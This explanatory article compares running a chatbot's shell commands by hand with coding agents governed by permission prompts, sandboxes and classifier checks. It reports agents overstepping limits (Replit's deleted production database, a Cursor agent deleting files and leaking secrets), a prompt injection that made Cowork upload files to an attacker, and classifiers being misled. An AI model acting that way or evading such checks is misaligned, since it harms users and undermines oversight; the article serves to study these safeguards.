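# People Who Run a Chatbot's Shell Commands and Paste Back the Output

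## How the copy-and-paste loop works

A person with a computer problem can describe it to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which will often reply with a command to run. The person copies the command into another window, runs it, and pastes the output into the chat, where the model uses it to write the next command. This copy-and-paste loop may run once or forty times. The model only writes text and never operates the computer directly, so the person decides what to do with each command.

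The person running the commands looks like a safeguard, standing between a fallible program and a machine that will carry out almost anything. People disagree about how good a safeguard it is. Some want a person to handle every command. Others put more trust in software that confines or screens commands and works the same way on the fortieth command as on the first.

### Commands, privileges and agents

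Most people operate a computer by clicking on things, but the older way is to type. A terminal is a window that accepts typed lines. A program called the shell reads each line, known as a shell command, and has the operating system act on it. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `rm notes.txt` deletes the file notes.txt without moving it to the trash, so its owner can't restore it from there. People can chain several commands on one line, and much of a command's meaning depends on short options after a hyphen that a newcomer could not guess.

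A shell command runs with the privileges of the account that enters it, whether the user wrote the command or pasted it. Those privileges determine what the command can read, change or delete. An ordinary account can destroy its owner's files but usually can't damage the system. On Linux and macOS, an administrator account called root can do nearly everything. Putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it with root's privileges, often after the user types a password.

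A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. Some chatbots can also run code, but they run it on their maker's computers, which doesn't help with a fault on the user's own. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, connects the same kind of model to tools that run commands on the user's machine and read the output, so nobody has to carry text back and forth.

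### A full disk, in four turns

Suppose a small shop rents a Linux server for its website, and the site stops taking orders. The person who looks after the server knows a little Linux, finds the error "no space left on device", types it into a chatbot, and asks for help.

The model has only the error message and general information about servers from its training, neither of which includes the size of this disk or what the shop keeps on it. It suggests `df -h`, which lists each disk with its size and free space, and adds a sentence of explanation. The command only reads information, so there is little reason not to run it, though the person could still decline to paste the result, which goes to the company behind the chatbot. The listing shows that the 40-gigabyte main disk is 100% full.

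The output so far shows that the disk is full but not what fills it. The model next proposes `sudo du -xh --max-depth=3 / | sort -h | tail -n 15`, which measures the folders on the disk, sorts them by size and prints the fifteen largest. The command changes nothing, though the punctuation and the `sudo` at the front make it look alarming. It uses `sudo` because an ordinary account cannot look inside every folder; the person could remove it and accept an incomplete listing. The person could also trim the output before pasting it, since folder names sometimes reveal customers' names. `/srv/backups/2025` appears near the bottom of the list, at 19 gigabytes.

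The third suggestion is the deletion: `sudo rm -rf /srv/backups/2025`. The `-r` option includes everything inside the folder, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. The model has the folder's name and size to go on, and last year's backups sound dispensable. Unless somebody has mentioned it in the chat, the model has no information on whether another copy exists or whether the accountant still needs those order records. The person may well know, but the command is short and looks no more dangerous than the harmless one before it. Refusal matters at this step, when the person could run nothing, ask what the folder contains, or copy it elsewhere first. A stray space after `backups/` would make the command erase the backups for every year, including 2026.

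`rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the person has no output to paste and writes "done". That is the only information the model receives, and it suggests running `df -h` again as a check. The person might skip this, since the site is taking orders again. If they run it, it shows that the disk is about half empty. But the check only measures free space, so it would give the same result if the deleted folder had held the only copy of last year's accounts.

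### The same task under three other arrangements

Suppose the person instead installs a coding agent on the server and gives it the same complaint. In the most familiar arrangement, the agent shows a permission prompt before each command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical moment: partway through a task, the agent stops and asks to run a shell command, and the developer approves or rejects it. Here the person sees four prompts with the same four commands as before and can refuse any of them. But approving a command takes only a keypress, whereas in the loop the person has to copy it, change windows and paste it. The agent also reads the output itself, so the person can reach the deletion command without having looked at the list of folders, which in the loop they had to copy back to the chatbot.

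With an automatic check, a second model or a classifier evaluates each command before it runs. `df` and `du` should pass. The deletion also runs unless the check rates it as dangerous, and the check, like the agent, may have the folder's name but not the shop's reasons for keeping it. The person may see only a closing report that the disk has space again, and could refuse a command only by watching and interrupting in time.

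In a sandbox, the operating system or a separate machine limits which files and networks a command can reach, without judging the command itself. If the sandbox lets the agent read the disk but write only in its own working folder, the two listings run, perhaps with gaps, and the deletion fails. The backups survive, but the disk is still full, so the person must widen the limits or delete something by hand. If the owner had put `/srv/backups` inside the limits, the deletion would have succeeded. A sandbox is much better suited to writing and testing a program on a copy than to clearing a full disk, which requires changing the real machine.

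In practice, people combine these arrangements, for example by running an agent in a sandbox that prompts the user when a command needs access to something outside it. The table describes each arrangement on its own.

| Arrangement | Who runs the command | With whose privileges | Who sees the output | What stops a bad command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-and-paste loop | The person | The person's own, and root's if the line begins with `sudo` | The person; the model gets only what the person pastes | The person does not run it |
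| Agent with permission prompts | The agent, after approval | Those of the account that started the agent | The agent; the person, if they look | The person rejects it at the prompt |
| Agent with an automatic check | The agent, once the check passes the command | Those of the account that started the agent | The agent; the person, if they look | The second model or classifier blocks it |
| Agent in a sandbox | The agent | Those of the account, cut down by the sandbox | The agent; the person, if they look | The command fails when it reaches past the limits |

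Some tools fall between the rows of the table. Make Tech Easier's *ShellGPT* is a walkthrough of a program of that name that brings the model into the terminal. The user types `sgpt "how to find the free disk space on my system"` and gets a command with an explanation. With the `-s` option, ShellGPT also executes the command. Other people set up their own hotkey. They type a half-remembered command and press the key, and the model's corrected version appears on the line, where they can run it by pressing Enter.

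Termalin, a browser extension, adds a "Run on server" button to the commands in a chatbot's answer. According to Chrome Web Store's *Termalin* page, the user picks a server, sees the exact command (highlighted if it is risky), and confirms. The output then appears in a panel, and another click puts it in the chat's message box. This is almost an agent with permission prompts, except that the user has to start every command and send every reply. The page listed six users after an update in October 2026, so Termalin shows that such a design exists but is not evidence of how people work.

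### How common the loop is

The published figures measure related behavior rather than the loop itself. Anthropic (2025) came closest, sorting 500,000 coding interactions from one week in April 2025 by how the person and the model divided the work. One category, "feedback loop", covered tasks that the model completed with outside feedback, such as error messages that a user sent back. This category made up 21.3% of coding chats on Claude.ai, the ordinary chatbot, and 35.8% of interactions on Claude Code.

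Neither figure is a count of people pasting from a terminal. The category includes web browser errors as well as shell output. The higher figure is weak evidence of pasting because Claude Code can run commands and read their output itself. The Claude.ai figure is the relevant one, but it may omit some terminal pasting, since a chat about a full disk might not have counted as coding.

It is also out of date, because agents have spread very fast since. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code alone had reached 39% of developers, up from roughly 3% in the spring of 2025. Other samples give lower numbers but also show growth. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported that 37% of respondents in April used agents at work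 daily, up from 14% the year before.

Many developers who use coding agents also still use chat. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who already used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 54.5% named conversational AI among the tools they used for coding, and 91.1% used at least two tools. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid panel and did not aim for a representative sample.

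A much larger count appeared in October 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that in Stack Overflow's annual survey, 62.5% of the 17,464 people who answered the question used general chat tools and 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. Respondents could choose both. The survey asked about AI tools "in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so a developer who has a chatbot draft emails would count. The respondents were also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow reached mainly through its own site and mailing list.

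JetBrains asked a narrower question, about named products used for coding and development, and got lower figures. Its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 28% of developers used the ChatGPT chatbot for this work, 8% used Gemini and 7% used Claude's chatbot. By the middle of the year, ChatGPT had dropped to 17% and Claude's chatbot had risen to 16%, according to results relayed by IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some developers use more than one chatbot, so the percentages can't be added together.

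Between a sixth and three-fifths of developers still talk to a chatbot about code, depending on who asks and how, and nearly all of them have access to an agent. The surveys do not show how many then run the chatbot's commands in a terminal and paste back the output. They also leave out people who do not program but have a faulty laptop, for whom this loop may be the only option. In a 2026 report covering a broader public, Anthropic classed about a sixth of conversations as producing code or technical work. But that figure combines ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks as an agent, and the report too describes a shift from conversation towards long agentic sessions.

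### Why chatbots answer with commands

Chatbots often suggest Terminal commands to people who didn't ask for them, where a knowledgeable friend would probably name an app to open. Howard Oakley, who writes about Macs, offers an explanation in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why does AI tell you to use Terminal so much?*. Asked about a faulty disk, most human advisers suggest Disk Utility and its First Aid feature, while a chatbot goes straight to `fsck_apfs`, a command that checks the disk. Oakley's explanation is that language models are made of words. Commands are already text, but most Mac users work by clicking, which is hard to describe in prose, and much of the instruction that exists has moved to YouTube.

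The account is plausible, though Oakley does not test it against any model's training data. A simpler reason, which would hold whatever the model learned from, is that a chat window carries text, and a command can be copied from it exactly. Directions to a menu go wrong when an update moves the menu, but `df -h` has worked for decades. The command's output is also text, ready to paste, whereas someone who has been clicking must describe the screen or send a picture of it.

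A command can be easy to send and still be wrong. In March 2026 Oakley worked through ChatGPT's advice on finding out whether a Mac had ever detected malware. ChatGPT gave five procedures, all for the Terminal, although a user could easily have done two of them by clicking. None did what ChatGPT claimed. One searched the past 365 days of the system log, and ChatGPT said that if nothing printed, the Mac had removed no malware in the last year. Oakley's Mac held complete log records for only about four days. Another was supposed to confirm that the Mac's malware definitions were current, but on an older Mac it printed 6,528 lines repeating the same two names, with no dates or version numbers.

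This is one expert and one conversation, so it doesn't establish an error rate. It does show a kind of failure that the disk example lacks. These commands damaged nothing, but their output would have misled a trusting reader, and an empty result pasted back into the chat would have looked like good news. Oakley adds that chatbots seldom explain a command unless the user asks, and that commands often lack the safeguards that developers build into apps. An app will generally ask for confirmation before deleting 19 gigabytes of backups, while `rm -rf` deletes them without asking.

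## The case for having a person run every command

The argument for leaving action to people is older than these chatbots and grew out of a dispute about AI that did not yet exist. The Singularity Institute, a research charity, feared that someone would build an AI much more intelligent than people, that it would pursue the wrong goals, and that nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out how to give such an AI good goals. Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected the simpler option of building a program that gives advice and letting a person act on it. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent.

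### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can "consider, use and export or discard as I wish". He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by using their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays the calculation, including the action's likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a program whose instructions end with reporting the results clearly.

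The copy-and-paste loop divides the work in the same way. Karnofsky also considered data collection, the equivalent of running `df -h`. Some people had told him that a tool would need to do this, and that it is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could work with the data it had and, if it needed more, explain what to collect and why. He also thought people could stop reviewing particular data-collection steps once those steps had proved reliable, which is close to letting an agent run `df` without asking.

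But a chatbot is only part of the tool he had in mind, because it shows the action and usually leaves out the calculation. In the disk example, the chatbot gave `sudo rm -rf /srv/backups/2025` without listing the consequences or a second-best option. The person can ask for both, but the answer will be more text from the same model, which may not reflect how it arrived at the command.

### People who keep the model off the machine

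In July 2025, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, told programmers to avoid agents and move code by hand between the terminal and the chat window, because "this guarantees that you follow every process". He found that models left alone with substantial goals wrote fragile programs that were larger than necessary. Pasting also let him choose exactly what the model saw, whereas some tools showed it only fragments of a program. He advised programmers to write down everything they understood about the task, including solutions that looked good but would turn out badly.

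Sanfilippo was writing about the quality of code, and he promised to switch to agents as soon as they did superb work. By January 2026 he had switched. He gave Claude Code the design for some changes he had recently made to Redis, and it reproduced them in about 20 minutes. He wrote that it took that long mostly because he was slow to check and authorize commands.

In his July 2026 post, *Control the ideas, not the code*, antirez goes further. He argues that if programmers control the ideas in their software, looking at the code is "suboptimal and often pointless", and that nobody can review 5,000 lines a day. He still checks all the AI-written code that goes into Redis, out of respect for its users, but he expects reviews by the newest models to find far more errors than his own.

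This seriously weakens the case for pasting, at least for writing software. It matters less for repairs to a live server. A programmer can test code before anyone relies on it, whereas a shell command takes effect immediately, often on the only copy of the files.

Some system administrators don't give the model direct access to their systems for that reason. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, has built this separation into its command-line assistant. According to *Interacting with the command-line assistant powered by RHEL Lightspeed*, the assistant has no direct access to information about the system it runs on. If an administrator asks how much memory is free, it gives a command that will show the answer. Red Hat warns administrators not to rely on the assistant's answers without human review.

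People who run servers at home have worked out their own versions, one of which SangheeSon (2026) describes in *I still don't want to give Claude SSH access*. SSH is the usual way to open a shell on a remote machine, and SangheeSon considered it far too risky to let an AI use it. SangheeSon instead wrote a program that offers the model a fixed set of commands, which either read information or perform operations SangheeSon considers safe. One commenter, Harjot Singh, said that the worst outcome of a purely diagnostic design is "bad advice you can ignore". Another, Mykola Kondratiuk, pointed out that it is hard to decide in advance what is safe, since restarting a service can look harmless but set off other failures.

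SangheeSon's model reads the machine directly, whereas in the copy-and-paste loop a person relays the output. Both arrangements share the idea that a model may diagnose a fault but should not have unrestricted power to fix it.

### Benefits that do not need a reader

Defenders credit the loop with several benefits, and some of these would survive even if the person pasted every command without looking at it.

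One advantage of having a person run every command is that the model holds no passwords, keys or other credentials. The software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) explains that most people do all their work under a single user account, and there is no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and the keys for online services. A chatbot in a browser window avoids this problem because the user gives it no access to the computer.

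When a person runs every command, the model can't search the disk for a key by itself, or use one after the person has closed the laptop. But a pasted command still runs with the person's own privileges, so it can open a file of keys and send the contents to a stranger. The person might also paste a password back into the chat along with the rest of the output.

The loop also stops at every turn until the person acts, so they can halt the work by doing nothing. To stop an agent that runs freely, someone has to notice the trouble and interrupt it. However, the loop stops only between pastes, and a single pasted line can chain a dozen commands, schedule another for midnight, or start a coding agent.

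Finally, having a person run every command slows the work down. Forty commands at half a minute each take 20 minutes, so a mistake in the third command has some time to show up before the thirtieth. The website might go down, for example, or a customer might call. Sanfilippo's experience with Claude Code suggests that a human check can slow the work considerably even when approval takes one keypress, and pasting presumably slows it more. The delay helps only if the person stops when something goes wrong, and it is also the main drawback of the arrangement.

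These benefits limit how much can happen while nobody is paying attention, but they don't help anyone tell a harmful command from a harmless one. A person who pastes commands without reading them will delete the shop's backups just as an agent would.

### Benefits that need a reader

When most people call the person a safeguard, they mean that the person can screen out harmful commands. This works only if the person reads each command. To stop a harmful deletion, for example, they have to see the command, understand that it deletes something, and doubt that it should run. How often people do this has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the design of the loop.

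The person's knowledge of the machine works the same way. The shop's server administrator may know that the accountant still needs last year's orders, but this protects the folder only if the administrator realizes that the command on the screen would affect those orders. The administrator could instead mention the accountant at the start of the chat, which might prevent the bad suggestion altogether. But that would help just as much with an agent that runs the commands itself, so it is not an argument for pasting.

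Defenders also argue that pasting takes more effort than clicking "approve", and that the extra seconds give people a chance to look. *Make sure users read the commands before they click "run"*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes problems at the writer's company, which turned off automatic running. Among other things, the model had deleted entire files for no apparent reason and copied secrets into files under version control, so the company had to replace the secrets. But developers could still click "run" without reading the command, which is the behavior that worries defenders. The post suggests that Cursor periodically attach a fake malicious command to a real one, and yell at anyone who runs it.

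Having to paste each command may encourage people to read it, but the extra effort only helps if they do. It prevents them from approving a command with a reflexive click, though copying and pasting can become a reflex too. The forum post is about clicking and includes no counts of how often people read the commands.

The remaining claim is that the person learns. Red Hat promotes its assistant with the phrase "let AI teach you Linux". In one of its examples, the assistant answers a question about a slow startup with `systemd-analyze`, a command an attentive novice might remember. Sanfilippo also listed learning as a benefit of his 2025 method.

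Howard Oakley, the Mac writer who tested ChatGPT's malware advice, disagrees. In his Eclectic Light Company article, he writes that troubleshooting a Mac with AI is "neither instructive nor does it build understanding", because he thinks people come away with little more than a list of incomprehensible commands and a habit of pasting blindly.

Neither Red Hat nor Oakley measured what anyone learned, and they may be describing different users. People who ask what each option does will probably learn some Linux, unlike those who only want the site back. Sanfilippo now doubts that beginners gain much by checking a model's output, and he suggests they write their own small database or interpreter.

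### When the person cannot judge the command

The main objection to having a person run every command is that someone who can't evaluate the steps adds no judgment by carrying them out. Red Hat's instructions for its assistant illustrate this well, apparently by accident. The edition for an earlier version of Red Hat's Linux walks through an example in which a web server won't start. SELinux, a security system that restricts what each program may do, is blocking the server from using port 12345, one of the numbered channels that programs use for network traffic.

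The assistant soon suggests a command that is almost right, but it calls the port type `httpd_port_t` instead of `http_port_t`, and the system rejects the name. An administrator who knew SELinux might have removed the "d" and finished.

The person in the example asks the assistant about the error and follows its next suggestions, which include turning off SELinux enforcement, relabeling the web server's program file, and turning enforcement back on. The server still fails. The assistant then recommends a permanent change that lets the web server open outgoing network connections, which doesn't help either. After more errors and questions, the person runs the original command with the right name, and the server starts. Nothing in the example reverses the permanent change, so the machine ends up with looser security than the repair required.

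Red Hat wrote this demonstration, and it can't show how real administrators behave. Still, a human ran every command in it, as the defenders recommend, and caught none of the mistakes in advance. The machine's error messages did more to correct the assistant than the person did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, made the general version of this objection in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He argued that an adviser much better than its user will recommend things the user can't check. If someone asks a chess program why it chose a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program proposes a protein to cure cancer, the user may have to trust that it works.

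Yudkowsky saw a further difficulty in demanding explanations that people can understand, because a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the listener may choose misleading ones. He thought somebody needed to work out exactly what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion, and admitted that he had not got far with the question himself.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has repeatedly solved the problem of explaining its results. Google Maps does not plan a route the way a person would, he argued, but its display makes the result easy to judge. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is very simple compared with a human brain. He said it would be much harder to work out why the system that won a Netflix prize for predicting film ratings made a given prediction, because it blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its programmers still had good ways to see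 why it made its recommendations.

Shell commands are an easier case than the ones either of them discussed. A command is short, and it has a manual. The administrator can list a folder before deleting it, or try a change on a copy, without knowing how the model chose the command. For a competent administrator, this is a good answer to Yudkowsky. It doesn't help someone who can't interpret the manual or the folder listing, and chatbots attract many such people. For them, the defenders can point only to benefits that don't require understanding what they read, which are real but would not have helped anyone correct `httpd_port_t`.

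### Why people turn tools into agents

A different problem, according to Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, is that people will turn even safe tools into agents because agents are more useful. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. It can also choose which information to collect and what to try next, which can make it more capable than a system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky had similarly pointed out that existing car software adjusts the fuel mixture without asking the driver, because getting the driver's approval would be more trouble than it is worth.

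The recent history of the terminal fits this argument well. Copying text between two windows is tedious, and products such as Termalin have reduced it to a few clicks. Sanfilippo stopped copying text this way within six months of recommending it. Even Red Hat now also offers a server that lets AI models do administration and troubleshooting themselves, such as analyzing logs.

Karnofsky also moved some way towards the critics. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. The newer methods also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer, which removed much of the transparency he had counted on. He kept the idea of tools but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

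The defenders can reply that the fact that agents are popular does not show that they are safe. Karnofsky heard an early form of Branwen's argument in 2012, when people told him that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that such developers would be knowingly ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was to hinder them with security measures. A company can do something similar by banning agents from the servers its customers depend on. Such a ban is harder where individuals choose their own tools, and the surveys suggest that most developers have already chosen agents.

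But the owner of a home server can usually spare 20 minutes. SangheeSon's design also saves much of that time, because the model can run the diagnostic commands itself and wait for a person only when a repair isn't on its fixed list.

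## The case for sandboxes and automatic checks

People who favor sandboxes and automatic checks argue that the computer should enforce limits because human attention runs out. Even with 20 minutes to spare for forty commands, the owner of a home server may not read the fortieth as carefully as the first.

Anthropic has published this argument and built products on it. *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage it could do, which the company calls the blast radius. Better models make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts to control the risk, but found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they gave each one. This is known as approval fatigue. The company now puts most of its effort in this area into restricting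 what an agent can reach, so that safety depends less on somebody noticing a bad command.

Prompts can also fail an alert reader, because they show the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the agent had permission to act without asking. Someone who pastes `python3 setup.py` into a terminal sees no more than someone who approves it at a prompt, so the copy-and-paste loop has the same weakness.

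### How people avoid permission prompts

Many users of coding agents no longer approve every command. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands.

Such a rule can be sensible, for example if it only lets the agent run a project's tests, but most of these rules were much broader. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

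OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off. These users work for a company that makes coding agents, so they probably knew the risks.

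The figures are good evidence that people avoid repeated prompts when they can, but weaker evidence about people who paste commands by hand. A terminal has no rule for automatically allowing a chatbot's suggestions, so someone tired of copying and pasting can only read less carefully, give up, or install an agent. Installing an agent is easy, and it comes with all these shortcuts.

### How a sandbox confines a command

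According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code is off until the user turns it on. Claude Code then runs the agent's shell commands under limits that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that a command starts has the same limits. The contents of `setup.py` therefore matter less, because the script can reach only what the sandbox allows.

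The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder, and any others the user has added. Even within the project folder, it can't change certain files, such as Claude Code's own settings, because editing those could give later commands more access. But it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the requested address with a list of permitted ones, which starts empty. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a command could read a private key and send it to a stranger, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

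When a command tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the write and the command fails. When it tries to reach a new address, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the user, or is refused if the owner has locked the list of allowed addresses. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. With ordinary permission prompts, the user must approve the retry, but Anthropic warns that an allow-rule covering the command also approves the retry. A user with a broad rule for Python has therefore weakened the sandbox, perhaps without realizing it. A strict setting prevents these retries.

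Only some kinds of sandbox let the user throw the work away. The one just described works on the real project folder, so a bad deletion is permanent unless another copy exists. In the ordinary chatbot, Claude runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers whose files last only for the session. The company's Cowork agent runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. It can access only the folders the user has shared, but a bad command can still ruin those.

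Anthropic reported in a 2025 post that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands can run without approval as long as they stay inside the sandbox's limits. The post doesn't report how many sessions the figure covers or how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic's engineers may also set up their machines better than most people do.

The 84% figure has no direct equivalent in the copy-and-paste loop, which has no permission prompts to remove. But a person can sandbox the loop by pasting commands into a container or virtual machine, whose limits hold whether or not they read what they paste. This takes little extra effort when the task is to try something out, but it doesn't help when the problem to fix is on the laptop itself.

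### How an automatic check judges a command

Claude Code's automatic check is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that most actions never reach its classifier, which is a language model. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except very broad ones such as those for Python. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Most of what remains, including shell commands that change something, goes to the classifier.

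The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes file contents and command output, because these may contain a prompt injection, text that someone has planted to make a model follow their instructions. This deprives the classifier of useful information. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

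The classifier decides in up to two stages. It first answers quickly, without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reasons through the same material before deciding again. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

By default, Anthropic has the classifier block many actions, including running code straight from the internet, deploying to production, and sending sensitive data to outside services. It also has the classifier block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which should cover deleting the shop's backups. A general request to free some space would not authorize that deletion. The administrator would have to say that the agent may delete that particular folder, which takes more thought than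 pressing a key.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these thresholds. In an unattended run, there is usually no one to ask, so the blocked action does not happen and the agent carries on with other work.

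Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In newer versions, it is also the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though organizations that have applied Claude Code's settings for health data still start with manual approval. Most new users of Claude Code therefore no longer start with a prompt before each command.

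OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can typically change files only in the current workspace. When a command needs more access, Codex asks for permission. Auto-review, a feature OpenAI released in April 2026, allows a second agent to answer in the user's place.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720. The sandbox spared the user far more decisions than the reviewer did. Claude Code users who leave the sandbox off depend much more on the classifier.

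### Setting up a sandbox, and what it can't contain

A sandbox protects only people who use one, and many don't. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a new sandbox for Macs, includes a survey of 68 users of coding agents. Only 26 were using a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Most of those 35 had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the added security was not worth the effort. People who had used a sandbox complained about network connections and about having to set up their tools and logins again, but nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties.

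The survey is small, and researchers offering a new sandbox have a reason to look for complaints about the old ones. But Anthropic also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", and its documentation lists many tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, most database clients and plain `ssh`. The usual remedy is to exempt the command, which then runs with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

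Owners can also set a sandbox's limits too wide. In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a programming service, deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the accident to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

Supporters of sandboxes and automatic checks argue that one competent person can set the limits for everyone else. For example, a company can make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox, and Codex turns its sandbox on by default. This works well for an office of programmers, but someone using a chatbot to fix a faulty laptop has no administrator to set the limits.

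Even better configuration would not solve the shop's problem, since clearing a full disk means changing the real server. But the shop can at least give an agent less access than the administrator has. Cowork can share a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them, and the shop could let an agent access its old logs but not its backups. Somebody still has to know beforehand that the backups matter. Defenders of the copy-and-paste loop rely on the same knowledge, but they expect the person to apply it at every command.

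A sandbox can also follow its settings exactly and still fail to protect the user. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a shared folder instructed Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that do not carry the session's credential. Its engineers concluded that allowing access to an address also allows everything a command can do there.

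### What automatic checks miss

Automatic checks make mistakes because a language model has to infer what the user meant. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and its classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

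Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake will persist even as models improve, because users' requests are often vague and only the user knows the missing details. They also point out that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic makes this harder by hiding command output from the classifier.

But they do not want to return to constant prompts, which they think turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose that software filter out the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Their April 2026 survey of 21 products found none that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode, which has since become a default, comes much closer to doing so.

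In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI tools, accepts that automatic checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, though the testers missed far more. He would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary setup steps. In March, he had written that he trusted a sandbox "a whole lot more" because it restricts files and connections deterministically, whereas a classifier's answers can vary.

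The two companies concede much of this. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, but testers also misled it into approving commands. They advise against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its case for the classifier therefore depends on how many people are that careful.

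The companies also stand to gain from less supervision, since they sell the use of their models and benefit when customers leave them running for hours. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though teams that adopt a new feature early may have been more productive to begin with.

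This is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic paid outside firms to attack auto mode and published some of the failures. In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The sandbox is easier to check independently because Anthropic has published its code.

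### Commands that come back to the person

Both safeguards sometimes return a command to the user. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

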